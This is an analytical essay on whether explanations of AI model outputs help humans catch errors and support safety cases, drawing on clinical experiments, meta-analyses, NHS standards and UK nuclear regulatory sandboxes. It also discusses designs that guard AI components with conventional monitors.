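The most direct test comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two cases without the model and six with its predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map on the X-ray, marking the areas that had most influenced the model.

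Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of help changed that figure.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

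The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

The maps did show what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. One map marked areas outside the lungs of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. More faithful maps would not have solved this problem, because a heat map shows which areas influenced a model's output but leaves the clinician to work out why. A clinician who saw brightly marked bones might have assumed that the map was crude or that the model had detected something they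 had missed.

The experiment used written cases and only one type of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that better-designed explanations could help. But it weakens a common regulatory argument for transparency. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

In another experiment covered by the systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons saw the map last, so they may already have made up their minds.

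Researchers can also test whether people pay attention to the content of an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an exploratory test on ten cases. The researchers shuffled the scores in the explanations, so that each score belonged to the wrong input, and didn't tell the doctors. If doctors are just as confident in a dose when the scores are shuffled as when they are real, the explanations are reassuring them without informing them. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but more studies should use this method.

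### When people and AI decide together

The clinical results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

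People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but performed worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

Some arithmetic helps to explain the loss. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that people accept, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Their joint accuracy is $ar + (1-a)c$, which exceeds $a$ only if

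$$(1-a)\,c > a\,(1-r)$$

If the AI is right 99% of the time and operators wrongly reject 1% of its right answers, they have to correct 99% of its wrong ones to keep overall accuracy from falling. As models improve, fewer operators will manage this. But a plant might sensibly accept lower accuracy, since an unnecessary inspection costs far less than a seized bearing.

The average effect could also be near zero because good explanations cancel out bad ones. The experiments varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. They still suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence displays and more on how people and AI divide the work.

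Evidence from control rooms is much scarcer. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, report that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms, such as an assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft, is still in research and development. Until such systems enter service, nobody can count how many of the AI's errors controllers catch in daily work.

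### What helps people notice a wrong answer

Someone has to suspect an error before an explanation can help diagnose it. Adelard separates the first sense that "something may be wrong" from confirming an error, finding its cause and stopping it from doing harm. Feature scores might help a pump engineer find the cause. But an operator who sees an explanation with every alarm needs it to raise suspicion when the alarm is false, and the heat maps largely failed to do this. Some errors give no sign because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

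Operators are more likely to suspect an error when they have independent information. If an explanation shows that the pump model's warning depends on a bearing temperature of 90°C, the crew can hold a thermometer against the bearing housing. A reading of 70°C would expose a faulty sensor. An explanation such as "the model focused on the temperature history" gives them nothing to measure. Even with a thermometer, the plant needs an inspection or a second method of predicting failures to detect that the network has misjudged a correct reading.

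Expertise matters because people have to be able to recognise a bad answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Participants saw the AI's answer and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of example.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
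| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures, even if they accepted all its right answers. In the hotel review task, where they did little better than guessing on their own, they must have overruled at least four right answers in every 100 reviews. So people can catch many of an AI's errors without seeing its reasoning if they are good at the task. Adelard wants nuclear operators to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

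Operators also need time to check warnings and a reason to keep checking. The pump model's day of notice gives them the time. A person watching several alarms may have no attention left for the reasons behind one of them, but a quiet job can also make people careless. If the pump model gives one warning a week and 99% of its warnings are right, an operator who checks every warning will find a wrong one about once every two years on average. In their joint paper on AI, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators warn of this complacency, in which the person stops being an effective backup because the system usually works.

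More capable AI may make errors harder to notice. Stroeve and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how trustworthy it is. A language model's fluent advice could therefore cause more automation bias than a score alone would.

### Kegworth and the wrong mental picture

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland Flight 92, a Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the pilots knew earlier versions of the 737, in which the cabin ventilation was on the right engine, so they took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed. On the 737-400, the ventilation was on the left. The pilots shut down the healthy engine and increased power on the damaged one, which then failed. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in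 England, killing 47 people.

No AI was involved, and the crew had correct information. Several instruments pointed to the left engine, as did the passengers and flight attendants. The pilots' experience had misled them, which suggests that expertise alone isn't enough.

An AI system that announced a fault in the left engine and listed the relevant readings would have repeated what the instruments showed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an AI "co-pilot" would also have to work out what the pilots mistakenly believed and draw their attention to the evidence against it. In this case, it might have told them that smoke in the cabin of a 737-400 wasn't evidence of a fault in the right-hand engine, and that they should compare the instruments for both engines before shutting one down.

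Ordinary feature scores can't address an operator's mistaken beliefs, because they describe only the model. Suppose a loose temperature sensor caused last month's pump alarm, and tonight's operator wrongly assumes the same fault has recurred. An explanation showing that temperature contributed most to the alarm would strengthen that belief. The operator needs to know that a second sensor, on a separate circuit, shows the same rise. Inferring a person's beliefs is hard even for colleagues, so designers may do better to list likely misunderstandings in advance and show the evidence against each one.

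### Taking over from the machine

The handover problem arises when automation can no longer handle a task and a person has to take control. That person must realise they are needed, understand the situation and act before harm occurs. Adelard gives the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to recognise unsafe driving early enough to prevent a collision. At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so a driver who spends three seconds reading an explanation may react too late.

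Supervising a reliable machine also makes people worse at taking over. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology illustrates this with the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they no longer understood the situation well enough to recover. The article argues that the law can't solve this by requiring a human to intervene, because the supervisor is least prepared when the system fails.

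If the pump model replaces regular inspections, the crew may over the years lose the ability to judge a bearing by its sound and feel. They would then be poorly prepared to take over when the model failed, even with a day's notice.

Operators can also intervene when they shouldn't. Adelard points out that an AI may reach its goal by an unusual route whose first steps look like a malfunction. A short statement of what the system will do and why, given before it acts, could prevent a needless takeover. This seems a more realistic use of explanations than helping an operator who has only seconds to respond.

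### The "liability sink"

If people can't reliably catch an AI's errors, it is questionable to hold them responsible for doing so. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that clinicians could bear legal liability for errors they have limited control over. Adelard makes the same criticism of systems that include a "human-in-the-loop" mainly to take responsibility. The related term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

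A control room operator might be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. Explanations could make this worse, because after an accident a supplier could argue that the screen had shown the model's reasons and the operator should have noticed they were bad. The experiment with biased models suggests that blaming the operator on these grounds would often be unfair.

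Employers usually pay the damages, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that a lawsuit still harms a clinician personally and professionally. It adds that if software companies can't be liable for wrong outputs, they have little incentive to improve a product beyond what makes it profitable. Professional regulators can also act against a bad clinician, but no comparable body oversees software companies.

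Another reply is that the clinician makes the final decision and should therefore answer for it. This is reasonable when the clinician has the time, skill and information to judge the advice, but much less so when an organisation has withheld them, for instance by buying a closed model or expecting each decision in under a minute. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the work of ensuring that medical AI is safe to use falls to the individual clinician.

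Liability law may give suppliers reasons to leave out explanations and insist on human approval. Stanford HAI, a research institute, suggests that an opaque model that performs badly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. It also suggests that hospitals and practitioners may be more likely to be liable when a tool has a person in the loop. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that a human supervisor can't overcome poor design, and that liability should therefore shift from the people in the loop to people outside it. That shift would give suppliers a reason to test whether operators can do the job the design assigns to them.

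### Designs that may work better

Uncertainty displays are a promising alternative to explanations. The Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part two*, describes forecasting tools it built for Britain's electricity system operator, which has to decide how much reserve power to keep ready. Each recommendation comes with a measure of its uncertainty, and staff can see how it changes under different assumptions. A demand forecast of 30 gigawatts, give or take one, requires less reserve than 30 give or take four. Staff can therefore use the uncertainty to set the reserve without judging whether the forecast is right. They learn the actual demand soon afterwards, so they can check whether the ranges are reliable.

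The Smith Institute, which supplied the tools, reports no measurement of whether staff now catch more errors. Caution is warranted because Vaccaro and colleagues found that confidence displays made no significant difference, and Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation and should not be read as a probability. A neural network can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and displaying that confidence would then encourage the operator to accept the error.

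Another option is to have people decide first. Adelard suggests that an AI could run alongside an operator and raise an alert when the two disagree, with the operator making the final decision. For the pump, a technician would record their own assessment of the bearing before seeing the model's. This forces the technician to look at the evidence, keeps their skills in use, and can expose failures that the model misses, but it takes more work than waiting for alarms. Adelard also warns that staff might come to rely on the AI to catch their mistakes, and then let it take over the task.

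Designers could instead divide the task, giving the AI only the parts it clearly does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that set this division in advance. On average, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone ($g = 0.22$), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

Training might also help, though its effect on catching AI errors is poorly established. Adelard recommends that operators learn how AI systems fail and how to question their data, but it also says that the skills and habits operators need require further research. A plant could collect its own evidence by inserting wrong warnings into simulator exercises, some with convincing explanations, and counting how many the staff reject. If they rejected 29 in a row, the plant could claim with 95% confidence that they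 catch at least 90% of such errors under exercise conditions ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$). Staff who know they are in an exercise will be more suspicious than on an ordinary shift, so they would probably catch a smaller share of errors in normal operation.

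## What can an explanation contribute to a safety case?

Explanations may be more useful as evidence before a system enters service than as advice to control-room staff afterwards. Staff see one explanation at a time and may have only minutes to judge it, whereas the engineers who write a safety case have months. They can collect thousands of explanations, check them by running the model again, and look for patterns that would not be visible from a single alarm.

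Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for a neural network that uses 25 pieces of information about an intensive-care patient to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Staff who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes the patient needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The safety case uses explanations to trace errors to the data, to rank the inputs and to look for fragile predictions. The table applies these uses to the pump model and adds two that begin once a model is in service.

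| Use of explanations | Claim they could support | What else the plant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an error to training records | No large group of pumps has the wrong label | Maintenance logs for the suspect pumps |
| Rank the inputs | The model relies on readings that engineers know to be relevant | Tests that change those readings |
| Search for small changes that silence an alarm | One faulty sensor can't hide a failing bearing | Tests across the full range of readings |
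| Show reasons to staff | Staff can tell good warnings from bad ones | Trials with staff that include wrong warnings |
| Reconstruct a missed failure | The plant will find and correct the cause | Stored readings and the exact version of the model |

### Tracing errors to the data

Some patients in the ventilator records had their breathing tubes removed but needed them back within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed the tubes too early, and a network trained on these records could learn to recommend the same. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without them. Their accuracy differed only slightly. The researchers then randomly picked a test patient for whom the networks gave different predictions. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failed cases predicted this.

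To see which records had misled the other network, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on one test case $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training record $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the error that training reduces and $\hat\theta$ is the network's weights. The gradient on the right describes how the error on the training record changes with the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the total error curves as the weights change, and its inverse converts that gradient into a shift in the weights. The gradient on the left gives the effect of this shift on the error for the test case. A positive result means that the record increases that error. The obvious alternative, deleting each record in turn and retraining the network, is impractical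 for a large dataset.

Three of the 15 most harmful records came from failed cases. Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the training data and cited this result in the safety case.

The evidence is thin because it concerns one patient, and three failed cases in 15 records would be no surprise if failed cases made up a fifth of the data. An assessor would learn more from comparing the two networks on every patient who needed to stay on the ventilator. But influence functions are useful for deciding which records to check. If the pump model missed a failure, the most harmful records might come from pumps that a crew passed as healthy two days before they seized. An engineer could confirm this by checking a handful of maintenance logs instead of thousands.

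### Checking what the model relies on

An explanation can also reveal that a model relies on a cue unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their message classifier scored well in tests while relying on words such as "Posting". A safety case for that classifier might have included the argument that a high test score implies good performance on new messages. Without any failed test, one explanation led the researchers to suspect a flaw that defeats this argument, and a count of the word in the training data confirmed it.

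Showing that a model relies on the right inputs is harder. Jia and colleagues scored the inputs of their ventilator network with DeepLIFT and averaged the scores over the whole dataset. The five highest-scoring inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with a published checklist and the views of clinicians. Jia and colleagues chose a ranking over if-then rules because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules.

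This check can separate models that accuracy tests can't, as it did with the two ventilator networks that McDermid and colleagues compared, but it is weaker than it looks. An average can hide a small group of patients for whom age matters a lot. The scores also depend on the researchers' choice of reference patient, who had the lowest recorded value of every input and probably resembles no real patient. People are also good at justifying a ranking they have already seen, so the result would be more convincing if the pump engineers wrote down beforehand which inputs they expected and which they would reject.

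Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals to test whether a prediction was fragile. For one patient, the network put the probability of needing to stay on the ventilator at 0.93. A search found three sets of changes, each to at least five inputs, that would bring it below 0.50. They took this as a sign of robustness for that patient, and accepted that one patient isn't enough to show robustness in general. Even for that patient, finding three examples doesn't prove that no smaller change would work. All three sets included a successful breathing trial, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode. The researchers could test a smaller change by running the network with only the breathing trial changed.

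These explanations leave other parts of their safety case unresolved. The claims about data quality and software correctness have no evidence yet, and the safety requirement, that predictions be "timely", has no figure. Jia and colleagues also expect that a hospital would often need clinical trials before using such a network. If the developers updated the network, they would have to generate the explanations again.

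### Supporting users and investigating incidents

Once staff can see an explanation, it becomes part of the system, and the safety case has to cover its hazards too. Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help a clinician plan what a patient needs before the breathing tube is removed, but nobody had tried this with their network. Heat maps did little to help clinicians catch a biased model's errors, so the designers of a counterfactual display would need to test it on wrong predictions before claiming that it makes the system safer.

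Investigators use explanations after the event. McDermid and colleagues sort explanations by whether people need them before, during or after a prediction. A regulator needs an account of the whole model before deciding whether to approve it, while an accident investigator or a court needs an account of one prediction, perhaps months later. An investigator's findings can't support the original approval, but they can show which part of the safety case was wrong. Suppose the pump model misses a failure and an explanation suggests that it gave vibration no weight that night. The engineers might then discover that a new sensor reported in different units, which would disprove the safety case's assumption about sensors without invalidating its test results.

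### What a thousand sensible explanations can't show

Suppose the pump supplier explains 1,000 past alarms chosen at random, and every explanation names temperature and vibration. If the explanations are faithful, the plant can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of the model's alarms depend on those readings, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$.

It is no support for the claim that the model misses fewer than one failure in ten thousand. Imagine a good network that meets this limit and a poor one that misses every failure that develops while the pump runs at low load, about one failure in a hundred. Both use temperature and vibration, so both would produce 1,000 sensible explanations. Bayes' rule gives

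$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid E)}{P(\text{poor}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{good})}{P(E\mid\text{poor})}$$

where $E$ is the set of explanations. The last fraction is 1, so an engineer who thought the two networks equally likely at the start should still think so. The failures that matter here raised no alarm, and there was nothing to explain.

Explanations can still raise confidence a little by ruling out other kinds of bad model. Suppose the engineer begins with a 50% belief that the network is good, 30% that it uses the right readings but misses too many failures, and 20% that it has learned to recognise the brand of data logger. If the explanations rule out the last possibility, belief in a good network rises to $0.50/0.80$, or 62.5%, and more explanations would not raise it further.

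A direct test would need about 30,000 recorded failures without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. A supplier is very unlikely to have that many. The plant could make a weaker claim or protect the pump another way, but it can't replace the missing tests with explanations.

### Should regulators require explanations?

Researchers disagree about whether high-stakes models should have to be explainable at all, and much of the dispute concerns medicine.

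In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones. Jia and colleagues quote her argument that explanations produced after training "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary.

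This argument works against an explanation that tries to imitate the whole model, but it is weaker against a narrow one. The statement "The alarm would have stayed silent if the bearing had been just below 80°C and everything else the same" can be exactly true of the pump network, even though nobody could use it to replace the network. Such statements are incomplete, and the danger is that someone takes them for the whole explanation.

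Rudin's practical advice is harder to dismiss, and Jia and colleagues agree that an interpretable model should be preferred if it performs about as well as an opaque one. They compared six types of model on the ventilator data by how often each would correctly rank a pair of patients, one who needed to stay on the ventilator and one who didn't. The network they chose ranked 92% of pairs correctly, against 83% for logistic regression and 81% for a decision tree. On that comparison, insisting on an interpretable model would have roughly doubled the ranking errors. But a simpler neural network got only 78%, less than either interpretable model, so complexity alone was no advantage, and more work on the interpretable models might have narrowed the gap. It seems reasonable to make developers show that they tried. Jia and colleagues also warn that people may struggle to follow a supposedly interpretable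 model if it has many inputs.

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. London argues that careful testing justified these treatments, and that AI should face the same standard.

The comparison is strongest when a trial can measure the relevant risk, such as the risk that a model misses one case in a hundred. It is weaker when conditions change. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's, and knowing something about what the model relies on would help predict this. London's argument is also of little help to an engineer who needs to show a failure rate too low for any trial to demonstrate, although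 explanations don't establish that rate either.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argue that current explainability methods describe what a model did without establishing whether it was right to do it. They favor thorough validation of models instead.

Jia and colleagues accept the description but not the conclusion. They think it unrealistic to expect an explanation alone to justify a prediction, and leave that to clinical judgement. Their answer is more convincing for a safety case than for a hospital ward, because a team of clinicians reviewing a ranking of inputs can consult the literature and ask for more tests. A doctor with a patient waiting usually can't, and may invent a plausible justification for a bad prediction.

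Others argue that accountability requires reasons. A company that relies on a model to make decisions about people's safety owes those people a justification, and "the network gave a high score" isn't one. McDermid and colleagues share the concern, and describe most purposes of explanation as broadly ethical. But they point out that feature scores don't provide reasons in this sense. A model gives an input a large weight because that weight produced accurate results in training. The justification has to come from the people who chose the data, decided what counted as accurate, and set the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

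Accountability mainly requires a record of human decisions, which developers can keep even for an opaque model. The pump supplier could explain why it tolerates ten false alarms to avoid one missed failure without knowing how the network recognises a failing bearing. An explanation of an individual prediction matters when someone wants to challenge it, for instance because they suspect the model used their ethnicity. A regulator could reasonably require explanations for claims about what information a model uses and rely on test results for claims about failure rates.

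### A proposal for the NHS

The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which records each hazard and its controls. Neither specifies what evidence about an AI model's reasoning these documents should contain.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill the gap without creating any new documents. A developer would add explanations at five points:

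- When identifying hazards, the developer ranks the model's inputs and enters any worrying dependence in the hazard log.
- During validation, explanations of individual cases show whether the model's reasoning fits clinical expectations.
- In clinical evaluation, clinicians try out the explanations and report whether they can use them.
- Before release, the safety case links these findings to the remaining risks.
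- After release, the developer monitors whether the explanations change over time.

Gigiu illustrates the idea with a simulated model that predicts sepsis. SHAP scores showed that it gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The simulated team logged this as a hazard, added data and retrained the model. The new scores were better balanced, and the team included them in the safety case as evidence.

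The first half of this example is a sensible use of explanations, but the repair needs better evidence. The hazard was that the model would miss patients, and more balanced scores don't show that it misses fewer. To show that, the team would have to count missed cases among patients with unusual symptoms before and after the repair. The final point on the list has a similar weakness. A change in the explanations is a good reason to investigate, but a model can also get worse while its explanations stay the same. If bearings from a new manufacturer fail at lower temperatures, the pump model could miss these failures while still relying on temperature as before.

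Gigiu recognises that SHAP and LIME can give unstable results, and wants explanations to complement performance tests. But the proposal describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" in one place and as core safety evidence in another. A safety officer would need to know which is meant, because only the first is consistent with the evidence on faithfulness.

Nobody had tested the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. He suggested a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK programme that tests ways to regulate medical AI, and planned to build a prototype. He would start with lower-risk software, such as tools that help with clinical paperwork.

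### The UK nuclear sandbox of 2023

Nuclear regulators have looked at similar questions in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies discuss a mock safety case without deciding anything about a real plant. ONR and the Environment Agency ran what they describe as the world's first such sandbox in the nuclear industry, and published the results in 2023 as *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Adelard wrote the mock safety cases.

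One application was a system to help find defects in a plant's structures. Human inspectors find about 90% of them. The AI might advise on what to inspect or decide that some things need no inspection, which would save effort and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. The other was a pair of robotic arms handling highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container that technicians normally reach into through gloves. The AI could stop a human operator from making a dangerous movement or carry out the whole task under remote supervision.

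The participants did not think anyone could put a number on an AI component's reliability, and they worried that such numbers would encourage bad decisions. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI's probability of failure is 1. For the glovebox, that meant replacing the container with one strong enough to withstand any force the arms could apply in a fault. The claim that the arms can't cause a leak would then not depend on what the AI does.

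Under this rule, explanations can contribute very little to the most important claims. If an engineer must assume that the AI fails, understanding it better doesn't change the calculation. ONR and the Environment Agency present the assumption as temporary, until there are techniques for assessing the uncertainty in AI. Their key findings don't include explainability, and they suggest it may be prudent to treat an AI component as a black box.

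Participants paid more attention to people. They wanted users to begin with a "spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI's output, but foresaw that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling it. They proposed that an expert panel assessing defects could include someone to represent the AI's findings. That person would presumably need some account of how the system reached those findings, though the panel could also ask for the system's record on similar defects.

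### The UK nuclear sandbox of 2026

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results of a second sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved four UK regulators. The sandbox covered only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. It considered two uses of computer vision. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed using it to inspect radiographs (X-ray-type images) of welds, where a defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed using it for two separate tasks in characterising nuclear waste.

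| Task | What the AI would do | Target or current performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Clear each radiograph or flag a defect, then decide whether the defect needs action | Find 90% of defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews films with such defects and samples the rest |
| Measuring sludge | Estimate from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a container | Get at least two of every three drops right | Qualified staff decide |
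| Sorting waste | Recognise particular items | Finds about 80% at present; the aim is to keep sorting errors at zero | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

These targets are modest enough to test. A model that found 29 out of 29 defects needing action would meet the weld target, provided the defects were a representative sample. Enough defects may be hard to find because good manufacturing produces few bad welds, so the developers may need artificial data or data from elsewhere. They also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests can't show how often the system would flag a sound weld.

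A model that got 80% of sludge drops right would get at least two out of three right about 90% of the time ($3 \times 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.90$), but only if its errors were independent. They may well not be, because all three drops come from the same sludge and are seen through the same camera.

The other checks mainly cover what the AI has flagged. In the weld example, the radiographer sees every film on which the AI finds a defect that needs action, but only a sample of those it clears. If the sample were 5%, the radiographer would have about a 5% chance of seeing any given film with a missed defect. Explanations attached to the detected defects would not help find the missed ones. In the waste sorter, the gamma detector likewise checks only the items the AI identifies. A miss only costs money if the plant handles every unrecognised item as the more dangerous type of waste,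 but it could put radioactive waste in the wrong store if the plant handles them as the less dangerous type.

In its technical findings, ONR mentions clear explanations as a way to support users' trust, alongside transparent behaviour and visible levels of uncertainty, but warns that too much trust leads to errors. As evidence for assuring the model itself, ONR lists the suitability of the system, the data, the tests and the quality of the development tools, but not explanations. This is consistent with how the mock safety cases used evidence. Their main claims were that the developers had defined the requirements well enough, that the system met them at first, and that it would continue to meet them. Explanations could help an expert notice a missing requirement, but the other two claims depend mostly on measurement.

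Operators may struggle to obtain some of the evidence they need. Suppliers may regard their training data as intellectual property, yet the operator remains legally accountable and needs staff who can judge what it is buying. A plant that adopts a model from elsewhere has to assess it again, even if the task looks the same. ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax them as they learn how often the AI is wrong. Operators of the waste sorter could count missed items and false identifications during a trial, which would give them better grounds for relaxing the controls than explanations would.

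ONR found no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with UK nuclear regulation. This endorsement is limited because the sludge developers had not yet created their training data, the discussions relied on the information available at the time, and ONR doesn't treat the findings as a formal regulatory position. Neither sandbox measured whether explanations improved decisions.

### The international exercise

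Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise on detecting anomalies in live plant data gave explainability a larger role. According to ANS, they spent two workshops on their mock case and considered it generally important to make the AI as explainable as possible in every use, but they did not think this would be enough on its own where the safety stakes are high.

Their hardest example was using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. The monitoring tool then becomes part of the argument for a smaller safety margin, so a missed anomaly could do more harm. The participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model of the plant, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. They also wanted independent checks on the data and tight limits to stop anyone using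 the AI in conditions it wasn't trained for.

A physical model can provide an independent check on a network's answer, which an explanation can't. If the pump network classifies a bearing as healthy, its explanation describes the readings behind that answer. A separate calculation of how much heat the bearing should produce at the current load could show that the answer is wrong.

ANS's account gives no measure of how good an explanation must be. The participants recommended that the industry set up a group to write technical guidance on explainability, uncertainty, validation and the limits within which AI may operate. Until that guidance exists, an operator using explanations in a nuclear safety case must justify each one separately by showing what claim it supports, why the method suits that claim, and what result would have counted against the model.

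## Can a system be assured without understanding the model inside it?

The electrical trip stops the cooling pump when its bearing gets too hot, whatever the neural network outputs. The plant's operators can therefore make a strong claim about seized bearings without knowing how the network works, as long as the claim depends on the trip. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability" perspective, in which engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards that they can assure by conventional means. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, they instead try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions.

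Engineers used similar methods when they first put off-the-shelf software of unknown quality into critical systems. AI developers have been slower to adopt them. In December 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the company or national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards (runtime monitors). They criticized the frameworks for relying mainly on adjusting the model, because this makes safety depend on the same component that may be unsafe.

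Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum because an assurance case can rely more or less on the AI behaving well. A case based on the electrical trip doesn't rely on the AI at all. But a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to perceive the road, so the case has to rely to some extent on that guard. They suggest guarding it with something simpler, and so on down to a layer that engineers can assure conventionally. The layers in between only have to work well enough that the last layer rarely needs to act, so they don't have to guarantee safety.

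### Designs that limit trust in the model

The simplest design is a monitor that can override the model. An AI system might fly a drone anywhere in a permitted block of airspace, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. Keeping the drone inside the boundary doesn't require knowing why the AI chose its route. Nuclear plants already have protection systems that enforce limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, which are easier to measure than the detailed state of the reactor core. Designers can also change the task to make a simple monitor possible. A driverless shuttle needs AI to detect pedestrians on a shared road, but not on its own isolated track.

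The monitor needs a fallback controller that can take over. Adelard thinks a conventional system will rarely be able to do the AI's whole job, because if it could, the operator would have used it instead. It expects most handovers to be to a person. A more realistic fallback has a smaller job, such as bringing the plant to a safe state and keeping it there.

Fallback actions are often disruptive, so nuclear plants add a limitation system to make them rarer. The control system runs the plant efficiently, the limitation system corrects the plant when it approaches the edge of safe operation, and the shutdown system stops the reactor if it exceeds a safety limit. If the control system let the plant approach that edge 20 times a year and the limitation system corrected it 19 times, there would be one emergency shutdown instead of 20. The safety claim would still depend on the shutdown system.

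Another option is diverse channels, which are two or more systems built in different ways to do the same job. Airbus airliners have diverse flight-control software. Littlewood and Rushby reported in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that this software had flown for an enormous number of hours, apparently without a critical failure where the designers had used diversity.

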